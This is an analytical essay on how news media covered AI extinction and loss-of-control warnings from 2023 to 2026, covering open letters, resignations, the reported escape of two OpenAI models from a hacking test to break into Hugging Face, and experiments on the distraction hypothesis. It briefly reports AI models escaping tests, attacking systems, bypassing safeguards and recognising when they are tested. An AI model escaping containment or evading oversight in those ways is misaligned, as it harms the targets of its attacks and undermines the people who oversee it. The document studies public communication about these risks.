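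In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The news pushed the Trump administration into an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the following months the government restricted several powerful models, and two of Anthropic's later releases went offline for some weeks.

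This kept Mythos in the news into the summer, but the coverage was about hacking and national security. The claims also grew, and in June the Associated Press reported that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. One cyber analyst joked that the model would have had to drive to the National Security Agency's headquarters to reach computers with no outside connection.

The biggest of these stories began quietly on 16 July, when Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share AI models, announced that an AI agent acting on its own had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and carried out the attack.

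General news organisations then covered it widely. ABC News' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) is a video of more than four and a half minutes from 22 July, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models launched cyber attack* (2026) added two more minutes of coverage the next day. The American public radio network NPR carried an explainer, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In Germany, Deutsche Welle published Fatimah's (2026) report, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. An Australian site reprinted The New York Times' *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*, which refers to the "science-fiction potential" that AI companies had warned about.

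The two announcements, made five days apart, are the closest thing to an experiment in these cases. Hugging Face had already described the break-in and the autonomous attacker. OpenAI added a well-known name, admitted responsibility and disclosed the escape from the test. Coverage outside the technology press seems to have been thin until OpenAI's announcement, although nobody has counted it. If so, even a vivid incident needed a link to a famous company to get wide coverage.

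Most outlets also used OpenAI's description of the break-in. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel said that talk of models "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the machine. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, thought the real story was "completely reckless" testing and poor monitoring. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told PBS that the rogue-AI account was the wrong story. None of these critics denied that the break-in had happened.

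Politicians responded faster than they had to any earlier warning. On 23 July a White House official said Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the government shut down dangerous models. Lieu had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits.

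New events then kept the story going:

- Dozens of campaign groups and academics asked Congress to investigate what they called "a historic inflection point", as FedScoop reported. The notes to Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) cite coverage of the incident by the BBC, Politico and The Atlantic.
- On 10 August, 29 House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed break-outs of its own, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).
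- On 31 August, after new details emerged about the number of agents involved, a six-and-a-half-minute segment appeared in PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026).
- On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI questions with a deadline of 24 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* noted.
- A day later came news of an investigation by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, who gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

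The incident made loss of control a matter for Congress before extinction became the main story. The first bills dealt with rogue models and security audits. Hawley's letter, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, mentioned the chance that AI could "kill all human beings", but he was quoting Anthropic researchers who had spoken that week.

### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress. The letter's website showed 1,171 signatures at one point, news outlets reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August.

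The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development.

Some coverage simplified the request. The signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, if that became necessary, but ABC11, a North Carolina television station, ran a CNN report on its website under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The headline did fit some individuals, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment beneath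 the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

### The cases side by side

No study has measured how long each warning stayed in the news. The durations in the table are rough estimates based on the dates of reports, and the outlets listed are examples.

| Warning | Who spoke | News peg | Where it ran | How long it lasted | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and public figures, mostly outside the top labs | Open letter | BBC, Irish Times, Fox News | Weeks, then follow-ups | White House press secretary, briefly |
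| Hinton, May 2023 | A pioneer of the field | Departure from Google | New York Times, Independent | Days, then cited for years | None known |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives | One-sentence statement | Guardian, BBC, New York Times | About two weeks, then as background to the summit | British government |
| Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of an OpenAI safety team | Resignation | Mainly technology and business press | About a week | Five senators, two months later |
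| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Former OpenAI researcher and colleagues | Publication | New York Times, podcasts | Weeks, at a low level | A remark by Vance |
| Claude blackmail test, May 2025 | Anthropic | Report on a new model | BBC, later CBS | Days, then retold for months | None known |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Publication | Reviews, radio, podcasts | Weeks | None known |
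| Superintelligence letter, October 2025 | More than 800 public figures | Open letter | International press | Days | None known |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Head of an Anthropic safety team | Resignation | Global News and others | Days | None known |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Model withheld from release | Axios, Associated Press | Months, as a security story | Trump administration |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Disclosure of a break-in | ABC, NPR, PBS, BBC | At least seven weeks | White House, both parties in Congress |
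| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees | Open letter | CNN, Fortune, Axios | Days, then as background | None known beyond Altman's talks |

### Which explanations survive the failures?

Leike's and Sharma's warnings did not get lasting coverage, even though both had run AI safety research. The pause letter came mostly from people outside the leading companies, yet it stayed in the news longer than either resignation. An insider may be more convincing to people who read the story, but that does not ensure weeks of coverage.

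Fame helped Hinton and the statement's signatories get coverage in 2023, but it has not always been enough. Hawking and Musk had given equally stark warnings for years without making extinction a regular news subject, and a prince and a billionaire did little better in 2025. The difference in 2023 was novelty. Millions of people had just tried ChatGPT, and most had never heard its makers say that such technology might kill them. It is hard to surprise readers twice with the same claim, and Harcup and O'Neill found surprise in almost half of British page leads.

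A short, quotable sentence seems to help a warning get reported, but not to keep it in the news. The 22-word statement was widely covered. Leike's "shiny products" and Sharma's "world is in peril" were even shorter, but reporters quoted them and then moved on to other stories. Sharma's phrase was also hard to follow up because a reporter would first have to work out which peril it referred to.

Political reaction is hard to treat as a cause of coverage, because officials both respond to big stories and make them bigger. The order is fairly clear in July 2026, when national coverage came on 21 and 22 July and the bills followed on 23 July. Politicians didn't start that story, but their letters and deadlines gave reporters reasons to return to it. Sunak's summit also gave them reasons to return to the warnings of 2023. Senators wrote to OpenAI about two months after Leike left, too late to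 sustain coverage. Bennett's theory of indexing would predict this pattern, but a handful of cases can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that officials and editors were reacting to the same event.

After 2023, the warnings that got the most attention came from incidents, though some incidents got much more than others. Anthropic disclosed break-outs in the same month as OpenAI, and PBS News Hour mentions similar events at Meta, but the two senators who demanded answers in September wrote to OpenAI. Being first seems to matter, as does having a victim that can confirm the damage. Coverage of an incident also focuses on its immediate subject. Mythos and Hugging Face led to far more political activity than the book did, but a viewer could have followed either story for weeks and learned about hacking, with extinction mentioned only briefly near the end.

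These conclusions rest on a dozen cases that people still remember. The list leaves out warnings that nobody reported, so it probably makes the average warning look more successful than it was. Competing news also affects coverage, and nobody can say how much *AI 2027* would have received in a week without tariff news. Searching one archive for the thirty days after each warning would settle some of these questions, and would be no harder than the search Nerlich did in 2023.

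*Pacing the Frontier* is the hardest failure to explain. Its signatories included insiders at the top of their companies and other well-known names, and it came out a week after a vivid incident, when Congress was already paying attention. Lichtenberg nonetheless ranks its effect far below that of September's resignation. There are two likely reasons. The letter never mentioned extinction and took about 150 words to reach its request for "technical and governance tools". Company bosses had also signed it. With Amodei's name on the letter and Altman claiming to have helped write it, reporters had no dissenter to set against the companies. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, a far less prominent employee, left Anthropic six weeks later and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

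## Why did one resignation put AI extinction at the top of the news in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI on X of "gambling with our lives". His posts had tens of millions of views within a day, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him overnight. ABC and NBC are first recorded leading their evening news with the story on 14 September, six days later. By then, leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and politicians from both parties had joined them. The resignation started the story, but these calls probably helped it reach the top of the evening news.

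### The first 24 hours

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The most detailed timeline comes from The Daily Wire, a conservative site that calls the episode an "op". Just before 8 p.m. Eastern time, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive headlined "Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears". Within 20 minutes, Coxon posted on X from an account with almost no earlier activity. His thread had seven posts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

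Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at the two companies and that neither was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He expected systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low, but that he feared a superintelligence emerging from AI improving itself.

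Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks wrote that more senior people at AI companies tend to be more worried. He thinks they carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

Reporters picked up these replies quickly. The Next Web story *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) included Hubinger's answer by 3.33 a.m. Eastern time, about seven and a half hours after the Journal's exclusive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted both men in a story on 9 September. Huamani (2026) linked the resignation to the summer's break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

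That evening the American public broadcaster PBS opened its main news programme with the story. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) lasted just over seven minutes. PBS asked Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal why the story had become so big. He had helped make it big himself by interviewing Coxon for the exclusive.

PBS reported that Coxon's post had more than 70 million views. Earlier the same day, Huamani wrote that it had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views rather than people. Axios later reported 115 million views, and paddo reported 169 million by 13 September, about 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post.

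### From X to the evening news

Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The reaction was bipartisan, as Lichtenberg says, but uneven. The Daily Wire cites a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 House members who answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, and only three of those 22 were Republicans.

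Some of them had already wanted to restrict AI. JB Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, used the occasion to mention an AI safety law he had signed, and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause development.

Coxon spoke to Axios and to Bret Baier of Fox News on 9 September, and also appeared on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* remarked that he had become a notable critic of the industry "literally overnight".

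Then the companies gave reporters something new to cover. By 13 September, according to paddo, Dario Amodei had said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", while publishing a plan to keep building. The next morning Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown. ABC and NBC led their newscasts that evening with AI fears, Bonilla (2026) reported in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*.

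ABC led with AI again on 15 September, this time focusing on Donald Trump. David Muir opened with the president "rejecting the new and dire warnings" even as three rival companies agreed it was time to slow down. Muir reported that Trump had called it a "hoax" and had said the only guardrail AI needs is a high-IQ president.

Bennett's theory of indexing predicts a lead like that one, about a dispute between a president and powerful companies. It explains much less about 8 and 9 September, when coverage surged before most officials had commented.

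### What CBS and Fox did differently

Much of the available record of these broadcasts comes from their critics. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, the blog of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press for bias. He accuses the "Elitist Media" of campaigning to help the AI industry control its own regulators. The quotations from Guthrie and Muir come from a Fox News column written to show rival networks panicking.

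Both articles name programmes and dates, and the Fox column quotes the presenters directly. These details are probably right, because anybody with a recording can check them. But the critics chose the most dramatic moments of each programme and had little reason to mention any sceptic who appeared later. There seems to be no neutral count of the minutes each network spent on the story.

The complete PBS transcript is much calmer than the lines from ABC and NBC. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, asked whether researchers raise alarms out of self-interest, and pointed out that heavy regulation could stifle innovation. Ramkumar explained that the people issuing the warnings did not necessarily consider extinction likely. PBS might look as breathless as NBC if a critic quoted only its first sentence, that concerns about AI had "erupted across the tech world today".

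Bonilla praises CBS for taking a more nuanced approach and letting viewers decide for themselves. CBS probably led with the story too, since Bonilla calls it the "consensus top story" and the file name of his still from the CBS programme gives the time as 6.32 p.m., two minutes after the programme normally starts. CBS therefore differed from the other two networks in tone. Bonilla thought those networks hysterical, so his praise may only mean that CBS sounded less worried.

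Fewer people probably saw the CBS version. Its evening news averaged 4.04 million viewers a night in 2025, a little over half of ABC's audience, according to a profile in Fortune (2026).

Fox News interviewed Coxon and later mocked the attention he was getting. On 9 September he argued to Baier that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent systems, and Baier asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with anyone. Five days later, Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) joked that "a guy no one's ever heard of" had set off a flood of frightening stories.

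The same column argues that journalists who normally cover politics or war cannot judge the danger when the experts disagree. This is a reasonable objection to presenters who announce doomsday, but it applies equally to columnists who dismiss the danger. The column also acknowledges that most of the media had not joined the "doomsayers", and attributes the sense of crisis to the volume of coverage.

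### Which explanations fit the timing?

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some explanations for the first night but fewer for the network leads.

| Possible cause | When it was in place | First night on X | Network leads of 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to data centres | Spring 2026 | Possible background | Possible background |
| AI hacking incidents | July 2026 | Likely background | Likely background |
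| Newspaper exclusive and early reposts | Within about 35 minutes on 8 September | Yes | Indirectly |
| Confirmation by colleagues | Overnight, 8–9 September | Partly | Yes |
| Television interviews | From 9 September | No | Yes |
| Politicians' reactions | Mostly 9–10 September | No | Yes |
| AI companies' call for a slowdown | By 14 September | No | Yes |

"Yes" in this table means only that the timing allows it.

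The two background conditions cannot fully explain the coverage, because other warnings came out under the same conditions. *Pacing the Frontier* came out six weeks before Coxon's resignation, just after the break-in at Hugging Face. In the same week as the resignation, OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, set out his concerns for humanity in a blog post, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) noted. Pachocki is far more senior than Coxon, but he was not resigning, and the coverage did not centre on him.

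The hacking incidents are still a better-supported explanation than the data centres. Ramkumar named them when PBS asked why this warning had drawn so much attention, and Huamani brought them up in the third paragraph. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the public was more receptive to this warning than to earlier ones because the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's recent mathematical breakthroughs had persuaded people outside the industry that AI might concern them.

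Lichtenberg argues that data centres help explain the attention. There was little public backlash against AI when Hinton left Google and gave his warning in 2023, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills may have been readier to believe that the companies were reckless. This is plausible, but neither the PBS discussion nor Huamani's report mentions data centres. Surveying the same people about data centres and extinction risk before and after the resignation could have tested the idea.

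Several observers thought the reaction of Coxon's colleagues mattered most. Ramkumar said that others at Anthropic could easily have distanced themselves from him, and found it remarkable that a top scientist there agreed with him instead. Newport, who is sceptical of such claims, pointed out in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that former employees had said similar things before, and found the replies more shocking than the resignation. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* takes a corporate communications perspective and also concludes that a company can manage a critic who leaves, but that colleagues who publicly back the critic can be the bigger problem.

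This explanation fits the cases of Leike and Sharma. Both had led AI safety teams, which Coxon had not, but their resignations did not prompt a current colleague to give a public estimate of the risk of extinction. The explanation also fits the timing, since Hubinger replied before most newspapers covered the story. But he may have replied because the thread was already spreading. An hour-by-hour record of views could show whether the posts began to spread widely before or after his reply.

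Even that record would not be enough to separate several causes. A resignation, a newspaper exclusive, an unusually blunt sentence about everyone dying, and public agreement from inside the company all came within one night. With only one such night to study, there is no way to tell whether removing any one of them would have made little difference or left Coxon as obscure as most people who quit.

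### Did people believe it because everyone was repeating it?

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily it comes to mind, so publicity makes it seem more likely. More people then talk about it, which brings more publicity. Some also repeat an alarm, or keep quiet about their doubts, to fit in.

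A crowd can go wrong in this way even if everyone in it behaves sensibly. Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has a private hunch that is right 60 percent of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if their own hunch differs, because two decisions probably carry more information than one hunch. The same is true for the fourth person and everyone after that.

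Thousands of people can therefore agree on the strength of two hunches. In the standard version of this model, where anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 37 percent of the time. One person deciding alone would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so the crowd's agreement is only slightly better evidence than one person's opinion.

By this reasoning, 169 million views are hardly any evidence that Coxon was right, and no evidence that he was wrong, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg notes that a post can pass a visibility threshold because of an algorithm's timing or because a few large accounts happened to share it early.

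Still, some people who took the danger more seriously that week were responding to new information, not just copying others. They had learned from Hubinger's reply that the person who leads Anthropic's alignment research shared the fear. It is reasonable to give that some weight, but less reasonable to become more worried because another television channel has repeated the same estimate.

View counts don't measure belief, and many people share posts to laugh at them. To detect a cascade, researchers would need to know what people thought before and after, and whether they had seen reasons for the warning or only repetitions of it.

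### The exclusive, the reposts and DEY.

Coxon had talked to The Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, and its article came out minutes before the thread did. The Daily Wire cites a researcher, Parker Thayer, who found that officials from three AI policy groups reposted Coxon within 15 minutes. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had given money to each group or an affiliate of it on the advice of the same fund.

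The evidence doesn't support the Daily Wire's conclusion that Anthropic or its backers planned the resignation to frighten the public into accepting rules that would cripple competitors. Tallinn funds a large share of the organisations that work on AI risk, so any three of them are quite likely to have received his money, and their job is to react quickly to news like this. It is also unclear why a company preparing to sell shares would want its own staff to announce that it had no plan for controlling its future products. The Daily Wire itself says this looks like self-sabotage.

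Lambert has a more modest theory of "opportunistic media coordination". He suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups of his plans shortly beforehand and asked them to help spread the word, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out the same day, which made the effort look better organised than it may have been. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so widely.

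Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, later reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had booked interviews for Coxon. Other mentions of the firm appear to come from that report, so they do not confirm it independently.

Coxon doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the report. He told Baier on 9 September that he had not coordinated his resignation with a third party, but he was answering a different question, before the report appeared. His answer and the report could both be true if DEY. began work after the thread went viral, but his answer would be hard to defend if the firm was involved before 8 September. Either way, his answer was incomplete, because he had arranged the exclusive with a newspaper.

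Television bookings, whether or not DEY. arranged them, cannot have caused the first wave of attention, because Coxon's post had more than 70 million views by the evening of 9 September, around the time of his first known television interviews. A good publicist could have kept him on screen for the rest of the week, when the story might otherwise have faded as Leike's and Sharma's did. A publicist's help would not change the odds of extinction, but viewers deserved to know if a firm was helping him, just as they would with a company spokesman.

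### What reporters and their critics got wrong

Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10 percent within the next decade changed as it travelled.

| Who passed it on | How they put it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ramkumar, on PBS | "We think" the chance is more than 10 percent | One person's estimate became a group's |
| Bennett, on PBS | Coxon says "roughly 10 percent" | The speaker, and "more than" was lost |
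| Muir, on ABC | More than 10 percent, from "a former AI researcher" | The speaker's job |
| paddo | Over 10 percent "this decade" | The deadline moved forward by about six years |

Muir may have been thinking of Coxon, who was a former researcher. But the estimate was Hubinger's, and he still worked at Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported six days before. The mistake matters because ABC's viewers would have thought the estimate came from someone who had resigned in protest, when it came from the man Anthropic employs to work on the problem. None of these changes was large, and most made the claim vaguer rather than more frightening, but they show how easily Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" could merge into a single prediction.

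News coverage also simplified Coxon's position. Axios called him a whistleblower in a headline, although he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that it would have to. Ramkumar said on PBS that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", which was not quite right. Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

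The extinction statement of May 2023 was widely covered. Fortune's commentary overlooked that when it said the 2026 warning might be the first about AI to reach the mainstream.

The critics made mistakes too. Bode's complaint that the press had announced "human-level awareness" does not match the reports from those two weeks. The Wall Street Journal wrote about systems that might improve themselves and "spiral out of control". The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about models too powerful for humans to control, and Huamani about technology that might elude human control. On PBS, Bennett said the scenario was a chain of events involving a much more capable future system, and that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill people.

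Coxon came closest to a claim about awareness when he told Axios that AI models "know when they're being tested" and think about the fact. Researchers mean that a model recognises the signs of an artificial test, notes this in its written reasoning and may behave differently as a result, none of which requires it to feel anything. A reader could easily take the remark for a claim about consciousness, and Axios did not explain the difference. Bode was complaining about the press in general, so he may also have had other programmes in mind, but the one example he describes, from The New York Times, concerns Coxon's "rebellion" and not sentient software.

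Bode also denies that software has "slipped its leash" or is improving itself. But OpenAI had admitted in July that two of its models had escaped from a test, so software had escaped control at least briefly. Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Lambert thinks AI will speed up parts of AI research, but that human bottlenecks and the models' weaknesses in intuition and creativity will prevent runaway self-improvement.

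Bode is more convincing when he says that Coxon offered no evidence for the claim that mattered most. The summer's incidents show that companies cannot yet control their models reliably. Human extinction would require several more steps, and Coxon's television appearances relied on vivid possibilities, such as a million drones activating at once. Lambert, who believes Coxon was sincere, thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing, but he takes attacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously. Little of the September coverage included that combination of views.

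### From October to December

The story stayed in the news longer than earlier resignations had. Nine days after the thread, the full headline of Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) called Coxon the face of AI safety. A week later, Bode was already writing about the "tail end" of the news cycle. He thought it had ended with an appearance on Fox News, where Coxon suggested that Trump could make "a good solid deal with China".

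By October the subject was appearing in different kinds of stories. On 8 October, IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reported that Coxon was proposing AI rules for New York City, alongside news that models had bypassed safeguards in OpenAI tests. On 20 October, two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), were still responding in *Expert Comment* to the companies' warnings about their own technology. They argued that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

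In mid-November the news was largely about rules. The notes for *When The Chips Are Down*, an episode of the internet policy podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, list nine items. Four are about governments: two on an international pledge called the Paris Call for AI safety and security, one on New York's AI safety law taking effect, and one on Australia's plan for a regulator and compulsory reports of AI breaches. No headline mentions extinction. In one, Wired says that the AI safety debate "has lost the plot" and promises to reveal the real nightmares. The list is only a hint about the wider coverage, because the podcast's hosts choose stories about policy.

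Bode wrote in September that nothing had changed and that no AI regulation in the public interest would follow. The November headlines make that look too sweeping, but they don't prove that Coxon changed anything. New York's legislature passed its law in 2025, before he resigned, and Reuters linked Australia's plan to a breach by OpenAI. The resignation may have made such measures easier to defend or given reporters more reason to cover them. Comparing the number of extinction stories with the number of stories about AI laws from September to early December would show whether one kind replaced the other or whether both depended on what happened each week.

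## Does coverage of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

When extinction warnings led the news in September 2026, several critics argued that the warnings were drawing attention away from harms AI already causes. In the best experiments on this "distraction hypothesis", extinction headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Nobody appears to have measured whether extinction stories displaced other AI stories that month. Lawmakers have kept passing laws about present harms, though they might have passed more without the extinction warnings.

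### The critics' case

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether AI executives believe their own warnings, because warning about extinction conveniently lets them avoid dealing with the known damage from AI. Lennard's best point is that the executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against harms they could see, with mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms.

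Ball accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere but thinks the press was badly equipped to question them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he brought up the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He also cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warns that extinction talk can obscure these dangers, even unintentionally.

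Like other critics of the "gone rogue" reports about Hugging Face, Ball thinks journalists blamed the machine instead of OpenAI. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The problem here is how journalists frame a present harm, and running fewer extinction stories would not necessarily solve it.

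*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that extinction makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and neglect both the harms and the benefits of today's AI. Jecker told the University of Washington that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry about a sexist or ableist algorithm turning them down for a job or a loan. That might explain why they find extinction more pressing.

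Jecker and her co-authors propose taking extinction seriously alongside other ethical concerns, including threats to humanity that have nothing to do with AI. A newspaper could follow that advice and still publish many stories about extinction.

All these critics assume that attention is scarce. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say so explicitly in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where they argue that people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about where to look. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which counts against the claim that the industry as a whole promotes extinction talk to hide its present harms.) But even if attention is scarce, attention to extinction could come at the expense of a foreign war or a celebrity divorce rather than AI harms such as deepfakes.

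The distraction hypothesis claims that extinction stories take news coverage away from present harms, make readers less concerned about those harms, and divert lawmakers' attention from them. Any one of these three claims could be true without the others.

### Does one AI story push out another?

Media researchers have long thought that news subjects compete for space. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that newspapers, broadcasters and legislatures each have a limited "carrying capacity", set by things like column inches, airtime and staff. Four years later Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of agenda-setting, in which one issue gains public attention at the expense of others, and tested it on the American budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession of the early 1990s. Those were separate subjects, whereas extinction and deepfakes are both AI stories,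 so interest in one might increase interest in the other.

Television news has the tightest limits. Suppose present AI harms normally fill one minute of a 20-minute bulletin, and a three-minute extinction story takes time from everything else in proportion. Coverage of present harms then shrinks by nine seconds. But the producer may feel that one AI story a night is enough and cut the whole minute. Galtung and Ruge expected editors to balance the items in a bulletin in roughly this way, which gives the critics' argument some support.

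Stories about extinction and present harms seem to compete more seriously for reporters' time than for space on a page, because a news website can add an article more easily than a reporter. If several of the world's few full-time AI reporters spend a fortnight on Coxon, they are not investigating loan software during that time. This seems to matter especially for harms that no lawsuit or council meeting brings to a reporter's attention.

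However, extinction stories probably often mention other dangers too, since articles that named a harm in the 27-country count listed about three on average. Critics of extinction talk also describe present harms in these stories. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender raised environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers in a BBC article on why AI companies want people to be afraid.

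Something similar happened in September 2026, when two writers used the attention to extinction to write about the harms they cared about. Lennard's article appeared on 14 September, the day ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI fears. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) followed ten days later and used the debate about a future catastrophe to introduce the damage AI was already doing in areas such as health care and war.

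The subjects Lennard feared people would ignore had also been in the news shortly before. Lennard links to a New York Times article of 1 September about a ban on AI in New York's schools, and to a Guardian article of 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, about pollution from data centres' wastewater.

None of this shows whether coverage of other harms rose or fell after 8 September. Opinion writers can respond to a big story in an afternoon, but there is no public record of the investigations a newsroom postponed. Counting stories about deepfakes, data centres and chatbot lawsuits in the weeks before and after the resignation would give a partial answer.

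### What extinction headlines did to people's worries

The evidence about readers is much better. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
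| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Participants were split into four groups. One read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across topics.

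Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later decided this question mixed up two things, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

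The table compares the group that read about catastrophe with the control group. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, the changes for those harms should be negative.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
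| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
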